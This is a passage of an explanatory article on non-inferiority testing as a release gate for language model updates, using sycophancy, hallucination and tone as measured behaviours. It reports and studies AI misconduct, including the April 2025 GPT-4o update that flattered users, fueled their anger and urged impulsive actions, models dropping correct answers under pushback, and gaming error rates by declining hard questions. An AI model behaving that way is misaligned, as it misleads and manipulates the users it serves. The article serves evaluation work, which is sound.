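# Non-inferiority testing and tolerance margins for language model behavior

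## What does it mean to show that a new model is no worse?

Non-inferiority testing is a statistical method for showing that something new is not worse than what it replaces by more than a stated amount, called the margin (Δ). Medical researchers use it to compare a new treatment with an established one. A developer of language models faces a similar question when it replaces the model in use (the old model) with a candidate (the new model). The new model may write better code but also flatter users more, invent more facts or strike a worse tone. The developer needs a way to decide, before release, whether any such loss is small enough to accept.

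### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, the company responded by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives ahead of the user's text. On Monday it started a full return to the earlier version, which took around 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

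A longer post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update got through. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. No deployment evaluation tracked it either, even though staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company used its measurements of hallucination and deception more to track overall progress. Given the good results, OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called wrong.

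OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately therefore could not replace comparing the finished new model with the old one.

In the same document, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality issues as grounds for blocking a launch based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when the behavior is hard to quantify and the A/B tests look good. OpenAI did not specify how much additional sycophancy would stop a release, or what evidence would clear a model that testers suspect. A numerical release rule has to include both, and the evidence needed depends on who has the burden of proof.

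### Rates, chance and error

Testers give a model a set of prompts, and a grader (a person or a program) labels each response as showing the unwanted behavior or not. The behavior rate is the share of eligible responses that show it. The difference δ is the new model's rate minus the old model's, so a positive δ is a regression because the behavior is unwanted. The signs are often reversed in the medical literature, because trials of effectiveness usually count benefits. *Non-inferiority trials* (Scott, 2009), a review for clinicians, counts adverse events and places the margin at +Δ, the convention that suits unwanted behavior.

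A measured rate is only an estimate. If a model's true rate of bad responses is 10 percent across all the prompts it might receive, a sample of 100 responses will seldom contain exactly 10 bad ones. The count will usually be between 4 and 16. Statisticians call this scatter sampling error. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many responses.

Suppose that the old model flatters the user in 10 of 100 responses and the new model in 15 of another 100. The observed difference is 5 percentage points, but both counts are subject to sampling error. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, and the 95 percent interval for δ here runs from about −4 to +14 points. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that 95 percent is the share of intervals computed this way,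 over many valid studies, that would contain the true difference. It is not the probability that this particular interval contains it. The 95 percent rate is also no longer guaranteed if the assumptions behind the calculation fail, for example because somebody chose the analysis after seeing which one gave the more favorable result.

In a hypothesis test, the analyst states a null hypothesis about δ and then uses the data to decide whether to reject it. The P value is the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis's prediction as the observed data, assuming that the null hypothesis and every other assumption hold. If the P value is below a cut-off fixed in advance, usually 0.05, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result significant.

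This decision can go wrong in two ways. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and the analyst limits its frequency by choosing the cut-off. A type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, and its frequency depends on the sample size and the size of the real difference. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no worse"

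The usual test for a regression has the null hypothesis that the new model does no additional harm. In the flattery example, the interval includes zero, so the test finds no significant regression. This does not show that the new model is no worse, because the interval also includes an increase of 14 points, which would more than double the old model's rate. The sample was too small to tell. If the true rates are 10 and 15 percent, a comparison of 100 responses from each model detects the regression only about one time in five.

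A smaller test is even less likely to find a significant difference. With three responses from each model, the largest possible difference is that the old model never flatters and the new one always does. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives this outcome a P value of 0.10, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. A test of this size therefore can't find a significant difference between any two models. A gate is a rule, fixed before the results come in, that releases a new model or blocks it. If a gate releases a model whenever the difference is not significant, the developer can improve the model's chance of release by testing less.

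Medical researchers have long known about this mistake. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, judged that misreading non-significant findings was a far greater problem than overselling significant but unimportant ones. Scott cites a review of 88 trials from 1992 to 1996 that claimed to show two treatments equivalent. In 67 percent of them, the claim rested on a non-significant test for superiority, and only 22 percent had set a margin and sample size beforehand and then tested for equivalence. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, says that around half of scientific papers still report non-significant results as showing no effect.

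A non-significant result can be weak evidence that a new model is no worse, even if the test was large enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a regression that matters. Greenland and colleagues point out that a test can have 90 percent power against an alternative, return a non-significant result, and still produce data that fit the alternative better than the null hypothesis. For example, about 900 responses per model give roughly 90 percent power to detect a rise in flattery from 10 to 15 percent. If the old model flatters in 90 of its 900 responses and the new model in 114, the P value for "no difference" is about 0.07, which is not significant. But the P value for "a difference of 5 points" is about 0.12, so the data are more compatible with a 5-point rise than with no change. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to +5.6 points, which includes the 5-point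 rise and only just includes zero. Power is useful for planning a test, but the interval is the better guide to what the results show.

### Reversing the burden of proof

A non-inferiority test begins from the opposite presumption. It assumes a regression of at least Δ until the data rule one out:

- Ordinary regression test: the null hypothesis is δ ≤ 0, and the developer acts only if the data show δ > 0.
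- Non-inferiority test: the null hypothesis is δ ≥ Δ, and the developer releases the model only if the data show δ < Δ.

*Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the American drug regulator, the FDA, uses the same null hypothesis for medicines, that the new drug is worse than the established one by the margin or more. The new drug passes if the upper end of the 95 percent interval lies below the margin.

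Let Δ be 3 percentage points, an arbitrary figure for now. Under this test, the new model with 15 flattering responses in 100 fails on the same data, because the interval reaches +14. A new model with the same observed rate as the old one, 10 in 100, would also fail, since its interval still reaches about +8. A small test now counts against the new model instead of helping the developer, so a developer who believes in the model has a reason to collect more responses.

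The non-inferiority test also swaps the two kinds of error. In the ordinary test, a type I error is a false alarm about a harmless model, and a type II error, over which the analyst has less control, lets a regression reach users. In the non-inferiority test, a type I error is a false pass, in which the developer declares the new model non-inferior although the true regression is at or beyond the margin. The analyst caps the rate of this error in advance. EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft from the European drug regulator, caps it at 2.5 percent, which corresponds to using one end of a 95 percent interval. Power now means the probability that an acceptable new model passes, so low power makes it more likely that a good model is held back.

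OpenAI's launch process for the GPT-4o update included no sycophancy measurements, and the people who suspected a problem could not prove one. A non-inferiority rule would have reversed the burden of proof, so the missing data could not have counted in the new model's favor, because OpenAI could not have ruled out a regression of Δ or more. But the rule protects only against regressions in listed behaviors, so someone would first have had to list sycophancy.

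*Inherent Difficulties with Active Control Equivalence Studies* (Senn, 1993) argued that exchanging the two hypotheses does not by itself solve the problems of such trials, because the more alike two treatments look, the more reason there is to doubt that the trial could have detected a difference between them. Similarly, if a set of prompts is so bland that neither model ever flatters anyone, both models will have a flattery rate of zero, and the new model will easily pass the test given enough responses.

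### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

The same confidence interval for δ can be used to show superiority, equivalence or non-inferiority. It shows superiority if the whole interval lies below zero, which means that the new model misbehaves less. It shows equivalence if the interval lies between −Δ and +Δ, and non-inferiority if the interval lies below +Δ, no matter how low it extends.

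*Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011), an introduction to the method, lists five possible outcomes of a non-inferiority trial. The invented results below illustrate each with a margin of 3 points.

| Responses per model | Old rate | New rate | 95% interval for δ, in points | Conclusion at Δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | 7% | −4.7 to −1.3 | Superior, hence also non-inferior |
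| 2,000 | 10% | 11% | −0.9 to +2.9 | Non-inferior, not superior |
| 100 | 10% | 15% | −4.1 to +14.1 | Inconclusive |
| 10,000 | 10% | 11.5% | +0.6 to +2.4 | Worse, yet non-inferior |
| 2,000 | 10% | 16% | +3.9 to +8.1 | Worse, not non-inferior |

In the fourth row, the interval excludes zero, so the new model does flatter more, but it also excludes the margin of 3 points, so the new model passes. FDA describes the same case for drugs. Both results can hold because the margin is meant to permit small losses, which makes "non-inferior" a weaker claim than "no worse". A developer who publishes only the verdict conceals a regression established by its own data. Publishing the interval and the margin with the verdict avoids this.

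Non-inferiority is the natural choice among the three for most release decisions. A superiority requirement would block any update that improved coding but left flattery unchanged. An equivalence requirement would block the model in the first row only because it reduced flattery by too much. Equivalence makes more sense for a trait such as warmth, where a developer may dislike a shift in either direction.

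### Why medicine needed the method

The classic way to show that a drug works is to compare it with a placebo. Once an effective treatment exists for a serious disease, a placebo trial withholds that treatment from half the patients. Scott names heart attack, AIDS, tuberculosis and cancer as conditions for which a placebo group is considered unethical, and the FDA gives this as the usual reason for choosing a non-inferiority design, which compares the new drug with the established one. The new drug may be worth having even if it is no more effective, or slightly less effective. Schumi and Wittes give the example of a tuberculosis drug with a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects.

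The INJECT trial used this method to compare mortality under reteplase, a new clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, with mortality under the older drug streptokinase. As with bad behavior, a higher rate is worse. According to FDA, the trial had to rule out an absolute increase in mortality of 1.05 percentage points. The trial ruled out that increase, and reteplase reached the market.

In medical trials, the established drug often stands in for a missing placebo. The EMA draft describes the typical aim as showing that the new treatment would have beaten a placebo, not necessarily that it matches the established drug. A language model developer needs no such stand-in, because it is interested in the old model itself and can run both models on the same prompts as often as it likes without depriving anyone of treatment. The closest medical parallel is what the EMA draft calls non-inferior safety,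 which means evidence that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. FDA's guidance expressly excludes drug safety. Much of its advice on margins starts from the known benefit of the established drug. A rate of flattery or fabrication offers no such benefit, so the developer has to decide directly how much additional bad behavior it will accept.

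## How do sycophancy, hallucination and tone become measurable rates?

A non-inferiority test compares two rates, so the developer first has to turn a complaint such as "the new model flatters people" into a behavior rate. That takes five decisions:

- Population: the prompts the claim is about, such as requests for personal advice in English, and the settings under which the model answers them.
- Unit: what the grader labels and the analyst counts, which may be a response, a turn in a dialogue or a whole conversation.
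- Event: the unwanted behavior, with a written rubric that tells the grader what qualifies.
- Denominator: the units that are eligible to show the behavior.
- Refusals and abstentions: how to count a model that declines to answer, admits that it does not know or takes no side.

### Choices that can reverse a verdict

Which of two models looks worse can depend on the population of prompts. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, gave three models 353 opinions from tweets, in six languages, and classified each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral. In English, GPT-4o mini agreed with 63 of the opinions and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 39. In Chinese, GPT-4o mini again agreed with 63, but Gemini agreed with 151. A developer replacing GPT-4o mini with Gemini would have measured a fall in agreement of 7 percentage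 points in English and a rise of 25 points in Chinese.

A measured rate also depends on how the model is accessed. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same accounts of personal quarrels to four models through both the API, which programmers and most researchers use, and the web interface that the public uses. Pooled over four measures of sycophancy, ChatGPT-5.3 had a rate of 63.6 percent through the API and 81.6 percent in the web interface. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate fell from 68.3 to 60.5 percent, which reversed the ranking of the two models. Klem and Peters could not determine which feature of the web interfaces caused the gap. A developer who makes a claim about a consumer product should therefore test that product, with its system prompt in place.

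Klem and Peters also submitted each prompt three times through the web interface. On three of the measures, all three responses received the same label in only 75.8 percent of cases. But in 15 of 16 comparisons between the two channels, every run led to the same conclusion. One response is weak evidence of how a model handles a prompt, but a rate over 1,000 prompts varies much less between runs.

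Counting failures per response or per conversation can determine whether a regression falls within the margin. Suppose that the old model gives in to the user in 5 percent of its responses and the new model in 6 percent, independently from one response to the next. In conversations with five responses, the old model gives in at least once 23 percent of the time and the new model 27 percent. With a margin of 3 points, the regression is acceptable when measured per response (1 point) but not when measured per conversation (4 points). Real responses within a conversation are not independent, because each builds on the ones before. An analyst who treats 100 five-turn conversations as 500 independent observations will usually get a confidence interval that is too narrow.

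The definition of the event can change a rate fourfold. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged three models' answers to mathematical and medical questions and counted sycophantic behavior in 58.19 percent of cases. This total includes the 43.52 percent of cases in which the model ended up with a correct answer and the 14.66 percent in which it ended up with an incorrect one. Under this broad definition, a new model that was better at accepting valid corrections could be scored as a regression. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter rubric, under which agreement or warmth alone does not count as sycophancy. The user must express a belief or preference, the response must shift toward it, and the shift must make the response less sound, for instance by dropping a needed correction.

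A model that never changes its mind would easily pass a sycophancy test that counts only a narrow event. The multiple-choice benchmark in Sinha's *SycoBench-600* therefore also measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting wrong ones.

The agreement rate depends heavily on how abstentions, such as neutral replies, are counted. On the English opinions, Claude 3.5 Haiku agreed 11 times, disagreed 14 times and stayed neutral 328 times. Gemini agreed 39 times, disagreed 219 times and stayed neutral 95 times. Claude's agreement rate is 3 percent and Gemini's is 11 percent when all replies are counted, but the rates are 44 percent and 15 percent when neutral replies are excluded.

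Sometimes the denominator depends on the model. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a false claim only if the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question. This avoids mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, but it gives each model a different set of eligible questions. A new model that can answer more questions correctly will have harder questions in its set, and it may be more likely to agree with false claims on those. Its sycophancy rate can then rise even if it does no worse on any question the old model could answer. Restricting the comparison to questions both models can answer removes this effect, but it leaves out the questions only the new model can answer. Exclusions can change the rate substantially. In *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning*, which tests models on contradictory mathematics problems, GPT 5.2 has a sycophancy rate of 36.03 percent on the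 full set and 70.24 percent after some samples are excluded.

### What sycophancy benchmarks count

The most common design tests whether a model gives up a correct answer. The model answers a factual question, the user objects without giving a reason, and a reversal is counted as the event. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found 44 that studied models openly giving in to a user's error on a checkable claim. No subtler form of sycophancy appeared in more than 16. Reversals are easy to label because the questions have known answers, but they may reflect uncertainty or some other bias instead of deference. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) tries to separate these causes by presenting the question as a bet, either between the user and a friend or between two of the user's friends. In the second version, the user has no answer of their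 own for the model to favor.

Advice about a personal conflict has no answer key. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ELEPHANT benchmark, built partly from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether they were at fault. For these posts, the benchmark counts how often a model clears a user whom the readers blamed. Other ELEPHANT measures record whether a response validates the user's feelings, hedges its advice or accepts the user's framing. On open-ended requests for advice, models validated feelings in an average of 76 percent of responses, compared with 22 percent for human advisers. The human rate is a reference point rather than a target, because a distressed user may well need some validation.

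Klem and Peters used a later ELEPHANT test that does not depend on the readers' verdict alone. The model is given each side of the same quarrel in separate conversations. Each pair of answers is one unit, and the event is the model telling both parties they are not at fault. DeepSeek did this in 82.3 percent of pairs through the API and 43.0 percent in the web interface.

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tests how long a model keeps its position under pressure, which neither of the earlier designs does. Its benchmark, SYCON Bench, contains 500 dialogues of five turns each. In the debates, the model has to defend an assigned position while the user keeps disagreeing without giving an argument. In the other dialogues, the user presses a stereotype or a false assumption, citing personal experience or claiming that many others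 agree. Turn of Flip is the average number of turns before the model first departs from the expected stance, so higher is better. Number of Flip is how often the model changes sides. A model that becomes neutral fails in the debates, whereas a neutral reply counted in a model's favor in the study of tweets.

Turn of Flip is an average, not a rate. An average of three turns can mean that the model flipped at about the same point in every conversation, or that it flipped at once in some and never in others. For a non-inferiority test, the developer could instead use the share of conversations in which the model has flipped by a stated turn.

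### Do the measures move together?

Published comparisons suggest that these measures don't all rise and fall together, so the developer can't simply pick the cheapest. In each row below, the first model does worse on one measure and the second does worse on another.

| First and second model | First model is worse | Second model is worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9b-it (Hong and colleagues) | Turns before yielding to a stereotype: 1.23 and 2.36 | Turns before yielding in a debate: 4.67 and 3.25 |
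| GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Cheng and colleagues) | User's fault missed, one-word verdict: 52% and 45% | User's fault missed, free-form answer: 36% and 46% |

In the second row, even the posts and the readers' verdicts are the same. Only the format of the answer differs.

*No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison closer to an update. It compares Gemma-2-9B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The rate at which the model gave up correct answers rose from 58 to 75 percent, while the rate at which it accepted the user's framing of a quarrel fell from 35 to 24 percent. This shows that the two measures can move in opposite directions, but not that they usually will, because this training changes a model far more than a routine update does.

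*Syco-bench*, an undated set of four tests, also finds mostly weak correlations between its test scores across models. The tests include whether a model sides with the user against a friend and whether it plays along with delusions. According to the benchmark's website, some of the tests may be poor measures of sycophancy.

Ye and colleagues note that SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested and ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. This frequently cited reversal is less convincing because SycEval tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and ELEPHANT tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, and because the highest and lowest rates in SycEval were less than 6 points apart.

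There is also evidence that these behaviors share a cause. Sun and colleagues strengthened a signal inside the assistant version of Gemma that is associated with being in conversation with someone. The model then reversed its answers, validated users and accepted their framing more often, and it yielded sooner in debates. One kind of change can therefore move the measures together, although ordinary training moves them apart. Unless a developer knows in advance which kind of change an update will bring, they cannot infer from passing a pushback test that the new model is no worse at judging quarrels. Even when two models score equally on one measure, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that one may agree to win approval and the other to avoid conflict, and they may behave differently on new prompts.

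### Hallucination: errors per question or per answer?

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The rubric has to specify what statements are checked against, because a summary can misstate its source and still be true of the world. It also has to cover claims that the grader can neither confirm nor refute.

The denominator is a bigger problem. In the following hypothetical example, both models receive the same 1,000 factual questions and may decline to answer.

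| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 400 | 50 |
| Correct | 510 | 817 |
| Wrong | 90 | 133 |
| Errors per question | 9.0% | 13.3% |
| Errors per attempted answer | 15.0% | 14.0% |

The new model makes more errors because it attempts 350 more questions, but a smaller share of its answers are wrong. Per question, δ is +4.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from about +1.5 to +7.1. Per attempt, δ is −1.0 point, with a 95 percent interval from about −4.6 to +2.6. Both intervals treat the two sets of answers as independent samples. With a margin of 3 points, the new model fails on errors per question and passes on errors per attempt.

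Both calculations are correct. Errors per question measure how many false statements users will receive if they ask the same things as before, while errors per attempt measure how far a user can trust an answer the model gives. If the developer chooses between them after seeing the results, the new model has two chances to pass, and the false-pass rate can exceed the 2.5 percent that the test is designed to allow. The developer therefore has to choose the denominator beforehand, based on the harm the gate is meant to prevent.

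A model can lower its error rate, both per question and per attempt, by declining everything except easy questions. If it answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 2 wrong, its error rate is 0.2 percent per question and 2 percent per attempt, but it is nearly useless because it declines the other 900. A separate limit on the share of questions declined prevents this. The rubric must then define what counts as declining. "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1912" could count as an attempt or as an abstention, and a new model that hedges more often will benefit from the lenient reading.

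The hallucination rate for long answers also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. If 2 percent of a model's factual claims are false, independently of one another, then 18 percent of its ten-claim responses contain at least one error, and 33 percent of its twenty-claim responses do. A new model that has the same error rate per claim but makes twenty claims per response instead of ten would show a 15-point regression per response and none per claim.

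### Tone: yes or no, how much, or which one?

Tone covers traits such as warmth, bluntness and flattery. The expert testers who thought the April 2025 version of GPT-4o felt slightly off were judging its tone without a rubric. Excessive praise is one of the easier traits to define. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measure it separately from agreement, because a model can do either without the other.

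The simplest approach is a rubric with a threshold: does the response praise the user more than the work deserves, yes or no? This yields a behavior rate, and a margin of 3 points has a plain meaning, three more such responses in every hundred. An ordinal scale asks for the amount of praise instead, say from 1 for none to 5 for gushing. Here are invented ratings of 100 responses from each model:

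| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 50 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| New model | 5 | 20 | 65 | 8 | 2 |

If a rating of 4 or more counts as excessive, both models have a rate of 10 percent and δ is zero. If the threshold is 3, the rates are 30 and 75 percent. A yes-or-no label at 4 hides this broad shift toward praise, and it would also hide a shift from 4 to 5. Converting ratings to yes-or-no labels also reduces precision. For bell-shaped scores split in the middle, comparing yes-or-no labels takes about 57 percent more responses to detect the same small shift than comparing the original scores, and a split nearer either end takes even more.

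The average rating uses the whole scale and rises here from 2.22 to 2.82. But it treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and few people could say whether a rise of 0.2 is tolerable. An average can also combine different complaints. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a rating scale for perceived sycophancy in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. According to Ye and colleagues, that paper found three components that users dislike to different degrees: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement.

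In a paired comparison, the grader sees both models' responses to the same prompt and picks the more flattering one. This can reveal differences too small to change a rating, but it does not measure their size. If the new model adds one mild compliment to every response, it will be picked in every pair, even though no response is objectionable. The margin has to apply to the share of pairs in which the new model is picked, with a rule for counting ties, because the comparison does not produce a behavior rate for either model.

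The wording of the question matters because asking people which response they prefer could reward sycophancy. In three datasets of human preferences, Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred responses to personal questions contained more emotional validation and more indirect language.

### How far people agree on the label

A rate is hard to interpret if people cannot agree on which responses count toward it. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 descriptions of model behavior from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.184, while that of the average over all the experts was 0.960. The group ranked the behaviors consistently, but individual experts disagreed about how sycophantic they were. By the standard formula for averaging raters, three experts would reach a reliability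 of only about 0.40, and reaching 0.80 would take 18.

Agreement also depended on the behavior. Unwarranted praise averaged +1.74, clearly on the sycophantic side, while deferential language averaged +0.21, close to neutral. A gate for praise therefore uses a more widely shared definition than a gate for deferential tone.

A detailed rubric helps annotators agree. Three annotators working for Cheng and colleagues labeled 150 responses on each measure and reached a kappa of at least 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were familiar with the project and had discussed their disagreements in a pilot round, so the result is good evidence that trained people can apply the rubric consistently, but weaker evidence that users would label responses the same way. The automated grader, GPT-4o, matched the annotators' majority label more than 83 percent of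 the time. Its errors can hide or exaggerate a difference between models.

If two careful people disagree about whether to count 15 responses in 100, a margin of 3 points is small by comparison. Their disagreement may affect both models equally and leave δ much the same, but the developer can't assume this when the new model writes in a different style. The developer can therefore claim only that the new model is non-inferior on praise as a particular rubric defines it, and should publish the rubric and the level of agreement with the result.

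### Test prompts and real traffic

Most of these benchmarks use prompts that researchers wrote or selected because they might provoke the behavior, so the resulting rates do not show how often users encounter it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy in real conversations. The company sampled one million conversations with its model Claude from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and identified 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophantic behavior in 9 percent of them. The rate was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality. It was 18 percent when the user pushed back and 9 percent when the user did not.

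These figures are not directly comparable with benchmark rates, because the unit is a conversation and a single label covers unwillingness to push back, giving in when challenged, disproportionate praise and a lack of frankness. A Claude model graded the conversations, and people checked only a small subset of its labels.

The breakdown by subject shows how much the mix of prompts matters. Relationships made up 12 percent of the guidance conversations, so they contributed about 3 of the 9 points, and the rate for all other subjects was about 7 percent. If a new model halved the rate for relationships but added 6 points everywhere else, its overall rate would fall by about 3 points on a test set divided equally between relationships and other subjects, but rise by almost 4 in real traffic. To make a claim about users, the developer has to weight the test prompts by their share of use or report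 each subject separately.

Raw traffic also has drawbacks as a test set. The two models would have different users, and what users write depends on what the model has just told them. For example, if only conversations with pushback are counted, which conversations count depends on how each model provoked or placated its users.

Anthropic tested its newer models on real conversations that users had shared as feedback and in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. The new model received part of a conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, and continued it. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. This method is a demanding test of whether a known fault has improved, but a poor basis for a non-inferiority claim, because conversations chosen for the old models' failures leave out those in which only the new model would fail. A random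 sample of real users' opening messages, answered by both models, would include both kinds of failure but miss what happens later in the conversation.

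## How is the test carried out?

Once a developer has defined a behavior rate, the test takes five steps:

1. Fix the tolerance margin Δ, the false-pass rate and the number of prompts.
2. Run the old and new models on the same prompts and grade every response.
3. Sort the prompts into four groups, according to which of the models showed the behavior.
4. Estimate δ and its confidence interval from the prompts on which the models differ.
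5. Release the new model only if the upper end of the interval lies below Δ.

This section uses a gate for excessive praise as its example. The old model overpraises in 10 percent of its responses. Δ is 2 percentage points, which is a placeholder because a margin needs a separate justification. The developer accepts a false-pass rate of 2.5 percent and wants 90 percent power when the new model overpraises at exactly the same rate as the old one.

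### Fixing the rule and matching the runs

The developer has to fix Δ before seeing the results, because anyone who knows them can find a margin that the new model meets. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) preregistered a margin of 2 points for one comparison of decision models and kept it for every later comparison of accuracy. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tests quantized models, which store their numbers at lower precision, on 542 programming tasks. It uses a margin of 3 points and discloses that this margin was chosen after the data were collected. The verdicts hold only for a narrow range of margins, from 2.6 to 3.1 points, and two of the P values for non-inferiority are 0.051. With results that close, the nominal error rate means little unless the margin was fixed in advance.

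Both models then answer the same prompts under the same conditions. A mismatch in the prompt template or the number of repeats confounds the comparison, according to NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs*, the manual for a tool that compares test results.

Some responses will be missing, for example because a model timed out. Dropping those prompts is safe only if the gaps are unrelated to the behavior being tested. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that keeps pairs with only one response, but it makes the same assumption. If the new model times out on long emotional conversations in which it would have gushed, either approach makes it look better than it is. A cautious rule is to rerun the prompt and count a second failure against the new model.

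### The four outcomes

In the example, 1,576 shared prompts produce these counts:

| | New model: no overpraise | New model: overpraise |
|---|---|---|
| Old model: no overpraise | 1,368 | 50 (newly bad) |
| Old model: overpraise | 44 (newly good) | 114 |

The old model overpraised on 158 prompts and the new one on 164. The 114 prompts on which both did so add equally to the two rates and cancel out of the difference. Only the 94 discordant prompts contribute to it. With b newly bad responses, c newly good ones and n prompts, the estimate and its standard error (SE), which measures the sampling error, are:

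δ̂ = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

δ̂ is 6/1,576, or 0.4 points, and the standard error is 0.6 points. The upper limit is δ̂ + 1.96 × SE, or about 1.6 points. This is below the 2-point margin, so the new model passes.

If an analyst treated the same responses as two independent samples, the standard error would be 1.1 points and the upper limit 2.5, so the new model would fail. Pairing reduces the error that comes from which prompts were sampled. A sample with many prompts that invite praise raises both models' rates together and has much less effect on the difference.

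Medical researchers can seldom give the same patient both treatments under equal conditions. One exception is a stroke study that Hengelbrock and colleagues worked on, in which each patient had one ward round by video link and one at the bedside on the same day.

### How many prompts?

For two independent sets of prompts, the number required per model is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / (Δ − δ)²

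where δ is the true difference that the developer plans for, z₁ is 1.96 for a false-pass rate of 2.5 percent, and z₂ is 1.28 for 90 percent power. With both rates at 10 percent and δ at zero, each model needs about 4,730 prompts. For shared prompts, the share of discordant prompts ψ replaces the two separate variances:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ψ − δ²) / (Δ − δ)²

If 6 percent of the prompts are discordant, about 1,580 shared prompts are enough. The formula has the same form as the one in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) for detecting a difference between two models, except that it uses the gap between the true difference and the margin in place of the difference to be detected.

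The discordant share is hard to know in advance, but *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives its range for paired tests. When both models have a rate of 10 percent, the share lies between zero and 18 percent. At 18 percent the models' failures are unrelated, and the paired formula gives the same figure as the unpaired formula, 4,730. A small pilot can narrow the range. The developer can also count discordant prompts partway through the test, without looking at which model misbehaved, and adjust the number of prompts without learning δ.

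Power falls quickly if the new model is slightly worse, even when the regression is within the margin. With 1,576 prompts, 6 percent of them discordant, a model with a true regression of half a percentage point passes about 68 percent of the time, and one with a regression of 1 point passes only 37 percent of the time. Giving the model with the 1-point regression a 90 percent chance of passing would take about 6,300 prompts. A developer who expects a new model to be slightly worse has to choose the number of prompts with that loss in mind or accept that the model will often fail the test.

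### Pass, shown regression or inconclusive

The table below keeps 44 newly good responses in 1,576 prompts and varies the number of newly bad ones. Differences are in percentage points.

| Newly bad | Estimate of δ | 95% interval | Result at Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.4 | −0.8 to +1.6 | Pass |
| 60 | +1.0 | −0.3 to +2.3 | Inconclusive |
| 72 | +1.8 | +0.4 to +3.1 | Regression shown, possibly tolerable |
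| 110 | +4.2 | +2.7 to +5.7 | Intolerable regression shown |

With 60 newly bad responses, an ordinary test for worsening gives a P value of about 0.07. A gate that blocks only significant regressions would release this model. The non-inferiority gate blocks it. But the interval also includes a small improvement, so it would be wrong to report that the new model is worse.

The gate blocks the last three models, but each calls for a different next step. The model with 110 newly bad responses needs repair. For the model with 72, more data could still show that the regression is within the margin, but the developer already knows that the model has regressed. For the model with 60, the main problem is the size of the test, and a larger one may give a conclusive result.

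The release rule should set the number of attempts in advance, because a model whose true regression equals the margin has a 2.5 percent chance of passing one test but nearly a 5 percent chance of passing at least one of two independent tests. Adding new prompts to the old data and testing again also raises the false-pass rate, unless the plan accounted for it.

### Replacing the normal approximation

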